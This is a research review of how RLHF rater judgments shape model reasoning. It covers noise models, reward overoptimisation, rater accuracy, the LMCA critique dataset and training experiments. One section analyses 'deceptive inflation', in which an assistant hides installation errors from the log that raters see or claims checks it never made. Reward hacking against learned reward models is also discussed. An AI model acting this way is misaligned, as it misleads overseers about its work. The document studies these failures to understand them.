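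*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates a general result of this kind by Skalse and colleagues. If raters see everything and their noise has the exponential form, unlimited comparisons determine the true value of every outcome up to an added constant, which is enough to identify the best behaviour.

There is also a guarantee for the Borda count itself. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) contains a proof that, under the Plackett-Luce model, which extends this kind of noise to full rankings, the best candidate is better than the Borda winner by a factor of at most

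$$\kappa\,\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

Here κ measures how sharply votes follow differences in utility. The bound is about 2.2 at κ = 1 and about 10 at κ = 10, so the guarantee is, oddly, weaker for more consistent raters. The bound doesn't depend on the number of candidates, whereas the loss in Theorem 3.3 grows with the number of skills. But the bound applies to an ordinary election with one winner, and Zhao and colleagues study the harder problem of routing many groups of questions at once.

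They doubt that anyone can count on helpful noise. An algorithm would need to know in advance how inconsistency relates to the size of a difference, and a small change in that relationship brings the problem back. In their Theorem 3.4 the noise is still of the Bradley-Terry type, but the scores are linear:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{u_i}{u_i + u_j}$$

The algorithm can learn only the ratio of two utilities from these probabilities. Utilities of 0.9 and 0.1 produce the same 90% win rate as utilities of 0.009 and 0.001, so the algorithm can't learn which question matters more. The worst-case loss is then at least of order *m*, ignoring logarithmic factors. This is worse than √*m*, even though the raters provide more information, because this theorem no longer requires the utilities for each question to add up to 1.

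The doubt seems reasonable when the answers being compared are arguments. A rater may notice a misnamed philosopher every time but judge inconsistently whether an objection succeeds, although the objection matters far more. Inconsistency would then reflect how hard a difference is to judge, and an algorithm that treated it as a sign of unimportance would give the philosopher's name more weight than the objection. Whether real raters behave this way is an empirical question that none of these proofs can settle.

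### Adding a few scores

Cardinal feedback, which scores an answer's quality numerically, is a more dependable remedy. Zhao and colleagues borrow a result about voting, their Theorem 3.5, which shows that adding a number of scores proportional to log² *m* to the rankings keeps the loss below a constant, however large *m* is. If a model had 10,000 skills instead of 100, the number of scores would grow fourfold. With rankings alone, the √*m* bound on the worst-case loss would grow tenfold. The voting rule behind the theorem, Acceptable Range Voting, also comes from ordinary elections. The scores could be flags on especially poor answers or notes on how strong a particular preference is.

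Raters can supply a cruder version by declaring a tie unless one answer is clearly better. In the example, direct answering and checking would tie on the easy questions, and checking would still win on the hard one. If each tie counts as half a point, checking scores 4 and direct answering scores 3. Zhao and colleagues expect this to work only for a narrow set of problems, where a rough idea of success is good enough.

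Existing raters can provide this information. Many already mark one answer as "much better" than another, but developers lose that detail when they reduce the mark to a win. Cooper and colleagues' experts score critiques from 0 to 1, so their dataset already has the recommended form. However, the scores have to track real quality and mean the same thing on different questions. If an expert gives 0.7 to a decent critique of a trivial argument and 0.7 to a decent critique of an important one, the scores won't show where careful reasoning helps most.

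### Do raters penalise backtracking?

Zhao and colleagues think that rankings undervalue careful reasoning. Their main example is backtracking, in which a model stops partway through a solution, flags a possible mistake and tries again. Like checking in the example, backtracking wastes effort on questions the model would have got right anyway, but it corrects some answers that would have been wrong.

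Researchers used Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro to classify the backtracking in DeepSeek R1's answers to ten problems, and lightly spot-checked the results. The vast majority of the backtracking corrected nothing. They infer that R1 learned to backtrack as a general habit because it can't detect when backtracking is needed.

In another small test of 25 problems, they corrupted models' reasoning as the models wrote it. Inserting the word "not" at regular intervals lowered an ordinary Qwen model's accuracy from 40% to 28%, while a Qwen model trained on R1's reasoning stayed at 56%. Inserting "\*MEOW\*" lowered each model's accuracy by 12 points. The reasoning model's advantage therefore depends on the kind of corruption, so this is weak evidence that such models are more robust in general.

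The test of preferences used questions from MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and LiveBench, a mixed benchmark. According to the paper's appendix there were 50 from each. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote ten answers to each question, and Zhao and colleagues picked two correct ones, one with backtracking and one without. Gemini 2.0 Pro stood in for the human rater. In some runs it followed the labelling instructions from InstructGPT, and in others a one-line request to choose the better response. The main comparison set the longest backtracking answer against the shortest direct one. A second version used the shortest of each kind, to reduce the effect of length. The table gives the share of pairs in which the judge chose the direct answer:

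| Answers compared | LiveBench, InstructGPT instructions | LiveBench, short instructions | MATH, InstructGPT instructions | MATH, short instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest backtracking, shortest direct | 52% | 70% | 78% | 94% |
| Shortest backtracking, shortest direct | 56% | 70% | 72% | 78% |

The judge preferred the direct answer in every case, though only narrowly (52% and 56%) on LiveBench with the InstructGPT instructions. With at most 50 pairs, those two figures have a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so there may be no preference in those cases. The MATH results are much clearer. In all four comparisons, the judge chose direct answers more often when asked only for the better response, which suggests that the wording of the instructions matters.

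But the test covers only half of the argument. Both answers in each pair were correct, so the backtracking had no visible benefit, and a reader could sensibly prefer the cleaner solution. The effect on training depends on whether raters' preferences on questions like these outweigh their preferences on questions where backtracking turns a wrong answer into a right one, and the test left those out. The judge was also a model, and people may be more or less patient than it was with a writer who catches a mistake.

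Zhao and colleagues suggest telling raters not to penalise backtracking. Such instructions work when developers know in advance which habits they want, as they partly do for careful reasoning, where checking steps and weighing the strongest objection are obvious examples. They don't help training discover good habits that nobody has listed. Still, the worst case is not the usual one, since preference training can improve accuracy in mathematics, as in the rise from 76.0% to 81.5% on the GSM benchmark in RLHF Book's *from research to practice*.

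### Raters who see only part of what happened

Lang and colleagues keep the favourable exponential noise but drop the assumption that raters see everything the model did. In their main example, an assistant installs software by typing commands, and a person judges the result from the log. The assistant can redirect error messages away from the log. If the log shows no errors, the assistant may have left the system alone, or the installation may have failed and the assistant may have hidden the message.

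Suppose that an untouched system is worth 0 and a failed installation −1, and that a rater who sees a clean log thinks there is an 80% chance that the system is untouched. The rater would then give a failed installation −1 if the log shows the error, but −0.2 if the error is hidden. If the two were equally likely before training, training with β = 0.1 would make the hidden failure nearly 3,000 times as likely as the visible one.

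In their general model, the rater observes *O(s)* in place of the full sequence of events *s* and forms a belief *B* about what happened. With unlimited comparisons, RLHF learns the value that the rater expects,

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B\big(s' \mid O(s)\big)\, G(s')$$

where *G* is the true value. Training therefore favours whatever looks best to the rater.

Lang and colleagues prove that this goes wrong in at least one of two ways whenever the behaviour that looks best isn't actually the best. For any behaviour, the average apparent value minus the average true value equals the raters' average overestimate minus their average underestimate. Moving from the truly best behaviour to the best-looking one raises apparent value and lowers true value, so this difference grows. Raters must therefore overestimate the system more, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call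 the first "deceptive inflation" and the second, when it comes with lower true value, "overjustification", and they define both without reference to intent.

Inflation and overjustification both have plausible counterparts in written reasoning. A model that writes "I have verified this" when it hasn't is inflating its performance, and one that works through five pointless checks to impress a reader is overjustifying it. The theory fits omitted objections less well, because the rater can see the entire text but lacks the knowledge to notice what is missing. The algebra of over- and underestimation still holds for any rater whose ratings differ from the truth, but the results about recovering the truth depend on the theory's assumption about what the rater can observe.

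A rater who scores a misleading log scores what they believe happened, and consistent noise only helps the reward model learn that belief more precisely, so the remedies that work for rankings don't help here. Knowing how the system behaves does help. In the extreme case, a perfect Bayesian reasoner who knew exactly how often the assistant hides errors would discount clean logs by the right amount, and apparent and true value would match on average.

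A more realistic approach is to build the rater's limited view into the learning algorithm. Lang and colleagues show that this sometimes recovers the true values, but sometimes leaves so much ambiguity that the results can be arbitrarily bad. The approach also requires knowing what raters believe when they see each observation. Someone might be able to estimate those beliefs for a software log, but it is hard to see how anyone would do so for a philosophical argument.

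### Optimising a learned reward too far

The discussion so far assumes that the reward model learns exactly what its raters' judgments imply. In practice it learns from a limited sample, and the language model trained against it can exploit the reward model's errors as well as the raters'. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how this reward hacking develops. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a large reward model as the rater and called its scores the "gold" reward. They trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of its comparisons, then optimised against the smaller models while tracking the gold reward.

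They tried reinforcement learning and a simpler method, best-of-*n*, in which a model writes *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. With *d* as the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting model, the gold reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a' - b' \log d)$$

where the constants depend on the size of the reward model and its training data. For best-of-*n*, the gold reward peaks at *d* = *a*/2*b*. At twice that distance it is back where it started, although the learned reward is still climbing. The formula for best-of-*n* also passed a real test of prediction: Gao and colleagues chose it from data up to *n* = 1,000, and it held up to *n* = 60,000.

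Ordinary random error in the reward model can't fully explain the fall in gold reward. If the learned reward were the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, half of every gain in learned reward would be a gain in gold reward, so the gold reward would keep rising. A fall means that, for some types of answer, the errors grow faster than the real gains as optimisation continues.

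The reward models barely beat chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and improved steadily with more data beyond that. In this set-up, the usual penalty for drifting did no more for the gold reward than stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues caution that this could depend on their settings.

Over-optimisation also occurs in some later methods that train the language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula describes how these methods' performance rises and then falls, with GPT-4's preferences used in place of the gold reward. Correcting for answer length did not eliminate over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

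Gao and colleagues found no tidy rule for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad and colleagues propose one. In their theory, the gain over the starting model can't exceed

$$s\,\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons, *K* is the divergence the trained model may reach, *s* is how widely answers vary in quality, and *p* is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If *K* is small, the model has too little freedom to use what the comparisons show. If *K* is well above the logarithm, further optimisation gains nothing and risks exploiting errors. Developers should therefore let the model drift further only as the logarithm of their data grows.

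Additional comparisons bring steeply diminishing returns. With *p* = 1 and *K* large enough, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by about a quarter. At 2,140 comparisons, the number of expert ratings Cooper and colleagues had collected, the ceiling is about four-fifths of its value at 300,000. If the same held for arguments, a small set of very good judgments would be more useful than a huge set of mediocre ones. It might not hold, because the theory assumes that the quality of each answer is drawn independently from a normal distribution, and that assumption doesn't fit philosophical arguments.

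Aouad and colleagues tested the rule by using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the rater and training reward models of three smaller sizes on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Peak gold reward rose about as slowly as predicted, even when noise reversed a third of the labels. The exact formula is less certain, because a plain logarithm fitted the results for the smallest model almost as well, and slightly better with noisy labels. They selected or reweighted answers that a language model had already written instead of training a new one, and they left tests with human preferences to future work. As in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the rater's score also counted as the true reward, so the curves don't reflect any of the rater's own mistakes.

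## Studies of raters: who can judge the quality of reasoning

Raters make mistakes, and models learn some of those mistakes in training. The easiest way to look for them is to have several people judge the same answers and count how often they agree, but this can miss mistakes that raters share.

### How often ordinary raters agree

*Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports an agreement rate of 76% for raters whom OpenAI had selected for agreeing with each other, and 63% at Anthropic. Two people choosing at random would agree on half of all two-way comparisons, so 63% is fairly low. If every comparison were equally hard and raters erred independently, a rater would pick the more popular answer about three times in four at 63% agreement, and about six times in seven at 76%.

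Selecting raters who agree raises the agreement rate whether or not they are right. Anthropic's researchers chose not to select for agreement. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), they banned only a few workers with very poor data, and hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as good value as a smaller, carefully checked dataset. Diversity helps only with errors that raters don't share.

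Preference data rarely show why raters disagreed. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that the datasets researchers can analyse typically contain only the prompt, the two answers and the choice. A tired rater and one with a considered minority view would leave the same record. Lambert lists related open questions, such as whether hours of repetitive labelling change what a person prefers, and whether paid raters follow their instructions or their own values.

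Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some recorded choices aren't preferences, because people without an opinion will make one up when asked. In two RLHF datasets, they found that raters' inconsistency leaned in a particular direction. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. This shows that the choice of raters can determine the label, though not which verdicts were right. These raters were judging harm rather than reasoning, but people also seem likely to make up opinions when they compare two arguments about an unfamiliar philosophical problem.

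### Mistakes that an assertive tone hides

To measure raters' accuracy, researchers need a more reliable judgment to compare the ratings with. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) makes this comparison for summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides written by language models of the time. One group of crowd workers gave each text an overall score, and a separate group checked it for specific errors.

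Factual errors lowered the overall scores much less than refusals to answer did. Workers agreed fairly well about which answers contained factual errors (0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and much better about refusals (0.94). The researchers also included answers to the wrong question. Workers rightly gave these low scores, but they also marked them as less factual, although answering the wrong question doesn't make a statement false. A bad overall impression seems to have affected how workers judged the facts, which they were supposed to check separately.

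In a second experiment, hidden instructions told the models to write cautiously or authoritatively. Hosking and his co-authors carefully checked a sample of the answers themselves. The table shows how many answers each group thought contained an error:

| Tone requested | Factual error, crowd workers | Factual error, researchers | Misstated the request, crowd workers | Misstated the request, researchers |
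|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

As the tone became more confident, the workers reported fewer errors while the researchers found more. In authoritative answers, the workers reported factual errors less than a tenth as often as the researchers did. The workers also gave the cautious answers the lowest quality scores, and this dislike of expressed doubt matters for calibration.

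The rise from 12.5% to 24.6% in the researchers' figures could be chance. Their percentages fit samples of about 50 to 60 answers per tone, which would make it a rise from 6 errors to 14. The researchers also knew what they were hoping to find. The gap between the two groups is much larger, but the method of counting may have widened it. In the first experiment, Hosking and colleagues combined four judgments of each answer by majority vote, and the second used a similar procedure. If each worker independently noticed 30% of errors, this method would count only about 22% of them, because many errors would be noticed by only one of the four workers. Voting alone can't explain why reported errors fell as the tone became more assertive.

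Haste probably contributed too. Workers had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned 60 pence per pair of answers, at a median rate of more than £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes.

### Rating critiques instead of conclusions

The fullest attempt to have experts judge reasoning is LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), a dataset of rated critiques from Cooper and Oesterheld's group. Each item pairs a position, which may be a single claim or a long essay, with a critique of it. Experts rate the critique without having to decide whether the position is true.

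A critique's force depends on what the position already covers, so raters have trouble when the position covers too little. One position in the dataset is that selecting a deaf child through IVF is morally similar to deafening a newborn. The critique relies on the view that an act can be wrong only if it is worse for someone, and the selected child would otherwise not have existed. That view appeals to many people but faces well-known objections. The raters weren't sure whether to score the critique on its initial appeal or to take those objections into account, and they didn't always agree on a compromise. They would have had less to guess at if the position had covered that view.

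Experts score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions:

| Dimension | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | How much of the critique is true |
| Clarity | How precisely a reader who makes an effort can work out its meaning |
| Dead weight | How much of the critique contributes nothing to the argument |
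| Single issue | Whether it concentrates on one objection |
| Overall | How good the critique is, all things considered |

The first two scores have a numerical meaning. For a reader who initially found the position convincing,

$$\text{belief after} = \text{belief before} \times (1 - \text{centrality} \times \text{strength})$$

Suppose someone argues that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, and that either would establish Z. The probability of Z is then 75%. Refuting X would reduce it to 50%, a fall of one third, so the centrality of a critique of X is 1/3. If the critique only halves the probability of X, its strength is 0.5. The product of centrality and strength is 1/6, and the probability of Z falls by that fraction, to 62.5%.

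The overall score starts from this product, then goes up for insight or down for errors and vagueness. The product is more reliable than either of its parts. For example, four experts rated a critique of approval voting, which lets people vote for as many candidates as they like. Their scores for strength ranged from 0.55 to 0.94, but their overall scores ranged only from 0.27 to 0.35. Cooper and colleagues compare only the product because it is often unclear whether a critique fails to prove an important point or proves an unimportant one.

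Several of the rules are meant to keep superficially impressive critiques from scoring well. "X is wrong because of A" gets the same strength score as "X may be wrong because of A", so raters should ignore the confident tone that misled Hosking's crowd workers. A critique gets no credit for appealing to what most philosophers think. It gets a very low score if it refutes only one of two equally plausible readings of a position.

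A short item takes about 5 to 15 minutes to rate. The 2025 paper describes 951 critiques of 442 positions, with 1,458 ratings. The August 2026 version has 1,461 critiques of 560 positions, with 2,140 ratings, so fewer than half of its critiques can have had a second rater. One person, Emery Cooper, rated 946 of the 951 critiques in the earlier version and all but 16 in the later one.

Raters didn't see who had written a critique, but they could often guess. Models wrote about half of the critiques in the 2025 version, and these were weak more often than the others. Cooper's group almost always rated its own long critiques as strong. A judge could therefore score quite well by recognising writing styles. The experts also sometimes had to grade work from their own group.

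### Why the Aunt Dahlia critique fails

Under the rubric, judges score a critique's strength separately from its centrality and clarity. For example, one argument has the premises that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all her beliefs are true, and it concludes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. Critique 1 is that the first premise already contains an "ought". All three experts gave this critique full marks for centrality and clarity. It is central because, if it were right, the argument would no longer derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. But the experts gave it 0, 0 and 0.10 for strength.

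The objection fails because the first premise only reports her opinion. Someone who thinks Bertie has no duty to marry anyone can accept that report, but can't also grant that all her beliefs are true.

Another critique in the dataset, Critique 3, correctly places the hidden "ought" in the second premise, and the experts gave it overall scores of 0.95, 1 and 1. The two critiques begin with almost the same words and make the same kind of claim, but they place the "ought" differently, and that determines whether each is correct.

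Claude Opus 4 came close to recognizing this. It described the first premise as "grammatically descriptive", but then wrote that it "smuggles in" moral content through the belief it describes. It accepted the objection and scored the critique 1.0 for correctness, 0.9 for strength and 0.9 overall. The rubric could not correct the mistake because every later score depended on that judgment. A rater in a hurry could easily make the same mistake, since the critique is short and clear, and the wording of the premise does contain an "ought", as the critique claims.

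The 2025 paper's main measure, ranking error, compares how a judge and the expert order critiques of the same position. If the judge reverses a pair, the error is the gap between the expert's overall scores for the two critiques. If the judge ties them, the error is half the gap. Cooper gave Critique 1 a score of 0 and Critique 3 a score of 1, so reversing them gives an error of 1. Reversing two critiques that she scored 0.45 and 0.43 gives an error of only 0.02. The paper averages these errors over the pairs within each position, then over positions. Random guessing gives a ranking error of 0.173.

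### How far the experts agree

To test the ratings, the group chose 52 critiques at random from the dataset. Four people rated them all, a fifth rated 43 and a sixth rated 23. At first, none saw the others' scores. They then spent seven to eight hours in two meetings discussing their differences, and continued the discussion in writing. They were told to change a score only in response to an argument, not because they were outnumbered.

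Cooper and colleagues measured how far each rater's scores were from the final average, with half the weight on the overall score and the rest on the other dimensions. The raters were 0.08 to 0.13 away before the discussion and 0.06 to 0.07 away afterwards. GPT-5, the strongest model at the time, was 0.17 away. The comparison favours the raters because their own scores went into the average.

Almost all the large disagreements shrank to a gap of 0.3 or less. The overall scores for individual critiques show how much the difficulty can vary:

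| Position | Critique | Experts' overall scores |
|---|---|---|
| A moral "ought" follows from the facts about Aunt Dahlia | The first premise already contains an "ought" | 0, 0, 0.05 |
| Approval voting lets people vote honestly without having to think strategically | Voters still have to think strategically about how many candidates to approve | 0.27, 0.29, 0.35, 0.35 |
| Lacking money doesn't make people less free, because only active interference by others does | Someone born without legs is no freer to walk than someone whose government removed them at birth | 0.35, 0.70, 0.70, 0.78 |
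| The state should spread ethnic groups evenly across districts, by relocation if necessary | People have a right to choose where and with whom they live | 0.13, 0.40, 0.45, 0.70 |

In the case about freedom, the raters disagreed about how compelling the example was. In the housing case, they disagreed about whether someone who proposed relocation would already have considered the objection. Neither disagreement has an obvious fix. A critique based on an intuition will appeal more to people who share that intuition, and they may also be more likely to agree with the critique's conclusion.

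Most large disagreements arose because raters had read a sentence differently or had different ideas of how much detail a refutation needs. Vague critiques by models were especially hard to score. Some seemed to make a good point by accident, then gave an example that showed no understanding of it, and raters had to decide how much credit the point deserved. Raters also had trouble choosing scores between about 0.2 and 0.8, and sometimes couldn't find any reason for a difference of less than 0.3. Rewarding a model based on small differences in that range would mostly train it on noise.

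The group estimates from how closely the experts agreed that the best possible judge would reach a correlation of about 0.85 with their ratings. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes the measure used in the 2026 version as the correlation between a judge's overall scores and the experts' average. At 0.85, about 28% of the variation in the experts' scores would be unrelated to the judge's. If two experts' scores each had a correlation of 0.85 with the ideal scores and their errors were independent, their scores would have a correlation of about 0.72 with each other.

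The estimate can't account for mistakes that all the experts share. If they all undervalue a certain kind of objection, a judge who also undervalues it will score higher than one who values it correctly. A model that approaches 0.85 has therefore learned to judge like this group and mostly like Cooper.

### What 10,000 such judgments would cost

The timings allow a rough estimate, which is my arithmetic and not a published figure. It takes 5 to 15 minutes per rating, and assumes that discussion takes as long per critique as it did for the 52 in the test, counting only the four people who rated all of them:

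| Procedure for 10,000 short critiques | Expert hours |
|---|---|
| One rating each | 830 to 2,500 |
| Four independent ratings each | 3,300 to 10,000 |
| Four ratings each, followed by discussion | 8,700 to 16,200 |

One expert working full time would need between five and fifteen months for the first row. At an assumed $100 an hour, the rows would cost from about $83,000 to $1.6 million, and a large AI company could afford any of them. Finding enough people who are good at the work may be harder than paying them. Critiques of long essays would take more time.

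Rechecking scores may improve their quality in less time than discussing them. Cooper rechecked most of her scores on the 52 critiques before she saw anyone else's. Her distance from the final average fell from 0.123 to 0.077, most of the way to the group's distance after discussion. If a recheck takes as long as the first rating, it doubles the rating time, while four ratings and a discussion multiply that time by at least six.

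### Who counts as a qualified judge

If raters supply evidence about how good an argument is, they should be chosen for how likely they are to judge it correctly. Employers could test this on questions with an answer key. In philosophy, a test based on conclusions would only select people who agree with whoever set it. Choosing raters who agree with Cooper would have much the same problem, because it would favour people who share her training and assumptions as well as people who reason well.

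A better sign of a good rater is that their ratings don't depend on which side they favor. In the discussions of the 52 critiques, some raters disagreed about whether one critique's conclusion was correct but largely agreed about how strong the critique was. Researchers could test for this by recruiting people from both sides of a dispute and asking each to rate critiques of both positions. Someone who consistently gives higher scores to critiques of the opposing side would be a poor choice of judge, even if they had a distinguished career.

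LMCA's six raters are too few and too similar for such a test. Four of them wrote the paper, and Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have disagreed more about intuitions and conclusions. Crowd workers didn't rate the same critiques, so the dataset can't show how much expertise improves the ratings, or whether ordinary people would do nearly as well with the rubric and fifteen minutes.

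### Testing judges on known flaws

Another way to qualify a judge is to test whether they find flaws that other experts have already identified. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides five datasets for this purpose, covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban, an invented language with a strict grammar. Each dataset contains long answers or arguments, with notes on what is wrong with the bad ones.

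The medical results suggest that experts can be unreliable judges of a model's answers. The researchers chose 319 difficult multiple-choice questions so that GPT-4's answers would be wrong 80% of the time. Two clinicians reviewed each answer and the model's reasons for it, and each gave their own answer. They could search the internet and spent a median of 29 minutes per question. Their answers matched the official key only 51% to 59% of the time, and they agreed with the model more than half the time, even though its answers matched the key on one question in five.

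Partway through, the researchers told the clinicians that the model did badly on these questions. One clinician, who had worked on the whole set, then agreed with the model less often (58%, down from 69%) and with the answer key more often (58%, up from 46%). The others' rates of agreement didn't change. This suggests the model's reasons had swayed at least one expert. The size of the effect is unclear because nobody answered the questions without seeing those reasons. Some of the mismatch with the answer key may also come from differences between British and American practice.

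Recchia and colleagues excluded the 97 questions on which neither clinician had matched the answer key. On the rest, a single clinician accepted 92% of the sound answers but rejected only 44% of the flawed ones, so a rater like this would reward a lot of bad medical reasoning. When asked what was wrong with the flawed answers, the clinician described the same problem as the reference expert about a third of the time.

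Programmers did far better at deciding whether code worked, with 98% accuracy, but explanations of the code were harder to judge. Two experts' accounts of the flaw in an explanation matched 60% of the time when the explanation reached the wrong verdict, but only 26% of the time when it reached the right verdict through faulty reasoning. The experts may have just chosen different flaws to describe, and a model classified the descriptions as matching or not. Still, when Recchia and colleagues read the failures, they found that both models and people often missed subtle errors in arguments with a correct conclusion. Raters could likewise miss errors in a philosophical argument if they already believe its conclusion.

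None of the five datasets contains conceptual questions, and researchers used models to plant many of the flaws, although experts reviewed or rewrote them. The same method could be used to plant an equivocation or an invalid step in a philosophical argument. That would identify judges who miss definite mistakes. It would be less useful for finding people who can tell a serious objection from a minor one, the judgment on which LMCA's experts disagreed most.

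### Critiques and debate as help for raters

A rater who misses a flaw may recognise it when someone else points it out. In a 2022 experiment that Recchia and colleagues describe, Saunders and his co-authors showed people summaries alongside model-written critiques, and the people found about 50% more flaws than they did unaided. Such critiques could reduce the problem of omissions, because they can raise objections that the rater would not have thought of.

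Summaries are much easier to check than philosophy, because a rater can compare them with the original text to find what is missing or wrong. Model-written critiques of philosophical positions are often clear and confidently mistaken, like the one about Aunt Dahlia, and a rater who trusts them could end up worse off. Cooper's experience is one small sign of how much experts gain from models' help. She could see the best models' judgments when she rechecked her ratings, but felt that they added very little to the benefit of looking again. This was her impression rather than a controlled comparison, and the models' judgments were ratings of critiques, not new objections to the positions.

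In a debate, two models defend different answers and attack each other's reasoning in front of a judge, on the theory that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. In several experiments, judges chose the right answer more often after a debate than after hearing one model argue for a right or wrong answer assigned at random. Many of these experiments used questions about a story that the judge couldn't read in full. The debaters could support their claims by quoting the story, but there is no such text to settle a dispute about ethics.

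Debate may also favour positions that are easy to defend. Recchia and colleagues imagine a model that has to predict the next word in a document. It may be confident of the right word because of thousands of small patterns that it can't explain, but do better in the debate by choosing a less likely word with a simple explanation. Philosophical judgment may pose the same problem if it partly depends on sensing that an argument is going wrong before anyone can say why.

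A dishonest debater can also make an argument so long and tangled that its opponent can't find the faulty step. Cooper and colleagues expect this to be at least as much of a problem in philosophy as elsewhere, and partly for that reason they ask raters to score clarity. A low clarity score keeps a critique from winning just because nobody can follow it. But scoring clarity doesn't help the judge find the fault in an argument where every sentence is clear.

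## Training experiments: better reasoning or better style

Better raters would give better judgments, but a model trained on those judgments might still learn mainly how a good answer looks.

### What a fair test needs

The cleanest way to tell better reasoning from better style is to test the same model just before and just after preference training, on problems the raters didn't grade. If raters compare answers to chat requests and the model then solves more competition mathematics problems, it must have learned something besides how to please the raters.

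Experiments also need to control for format and length. A grading program marks a response wrong if it can't find the final answer, so better formatting can raise a score without better reasoning. Reward models tend to favour longer answers, but longer reasoning isn't always more accurate. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compares models that differ only in how training controlled their output length. In both mathematics and programming, accuracy rose with average length up to a point, then levelled off or fell.

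Training that brings a long-winded model closer to that point can therefore raise its accuracy even if the reward does not track good reasoning. To rule this out, researchers could train a second copy of the model on a reward for length alone. Companies that mainly wanted a good model ran the largest experiments, and their comparisons only partly meet this standard.

### Mathematics and code after training on chat

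The clearest before-and-after figures come from Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, who work at NVIDIA. They fine-tuned open Qwen3 base models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, applied RLHF, and only then moved on to rewards that a program can check. The table gives the scores on either side of the RLHF stage, for versions that always reason before they answer:

| Test | 8B before | 8B after | 14B before | 14B after |
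|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 83.8 | 86.4 | 86.9 | 88.4 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 71.6 | 75.1 | 81.1 | 81.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 56.7 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 72.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 64.2 | 67.3 | 68.3 | 71.3 |
| ArenaHard (chat, with a model as judge) | 71.7 | 89.9 | 76.9 | 93.1 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 66.3 | 45.5 | 69.8 | 56.2 |

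The prompts in the RLHF stage included no mathematics or competitive programming, yet scores rose on both. The gains in mathematics are small. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so a gain of 3.5 points is about one more problem solved, and the larger model hardly improved. The programming result is much stronger. LiveCodeBench v6 has 454 problems, so the smaller model's gain of 10.6 points is about 48 more problems solved.

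About 46,000 of the 82,000 comparisons used to train the reward model came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two datasets of human judgments. The remaining 36,000 or so were synthetic. To make each synthetic pair, the team rewrote a prompt to be slightly off-topic and had the stronger of two DeepSeek models answer the rewritten version. They paired that answer with the weaker model's answer to the original prompt, and labeled the weaker model's answer as better. They also asked strong models for subtly wrong answers, but this didn't work. The reward model therefore learned from the synthetic pairs to prefer answers that stay on the question, and learned much less from them about catching subtle errors.

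The human comparisons covered some science and code, so the reward model had been trained on some technical answers. But Wang and colleagues left mathematics and competitive programming out of the RLHF prompts because they trusted the reward model less on those subjects. In an early experiment, including the mathematics prompts lowered performance on AIME 2025 by 2%. If that result holds up, training with this reward model helped mathematics more when the prompts covered only other subjects.

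The reward model also had 72 billion parameters, far more than the models it trained. Some of the improvement may have come from knowledge already in the larger network, with the human preferences mostly helping to draw it out. When the researchers trained another model of 7 billion parameters with reward models of different sizes, the largest gave about 3% higher accuracy on AIME 2025 than the smallest. On code, reward model size made a difference of less than 1%.

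The large fall on IFEval also matters for careful reasoning, because after RLHF alone the models solved more programming problems but followed fewer explicit instructions. IFEval checks literal requirements such as word limits. Wang and colleagues explain that the qualities people like in an answer can conflict with these requirements, and they also blame an overlap in meaning between the RLHF prompts and the test prompts. A later training stage with checkable rewards more than recovered the loss.

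### How much of the gain is brevity

Wang and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to less rambling and repetition. After RLHF, the 8-billion-parameter model that can answer with or without reasoning used far fewer tokens (words or pieces of words) on programming problems, and its accuracy rose at every level of difficulty. The tests allowed 64,000 tokens, and a model that is still repeating itself at that limit fails the problem because it has not produced a program.

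A drop in unfinished attempts could account for much of the gain on LiveCodeBench. Suppose the fine-tuned model hit its length limit on a sixth of its attempts, and RLHF turned two thirds of those into correct answers. That alone would raise its score by 11 points, about as much as it actually rose. Both fractions are hypothetical, and the real share of unfinished attempts before and after training would show how close they are.

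The training indirectly encouraged shorter reasoning. It cut responses off at 12,000 tokens, and the reward model usually gave incomplete reasoning a low score because it had not been trained on unfinished text. A model could therefore raise its reward just by finishing sooner. Some of the lost reasoning may have been useful backtracking, which rankings could in theory suppress, but accuracy still rose.

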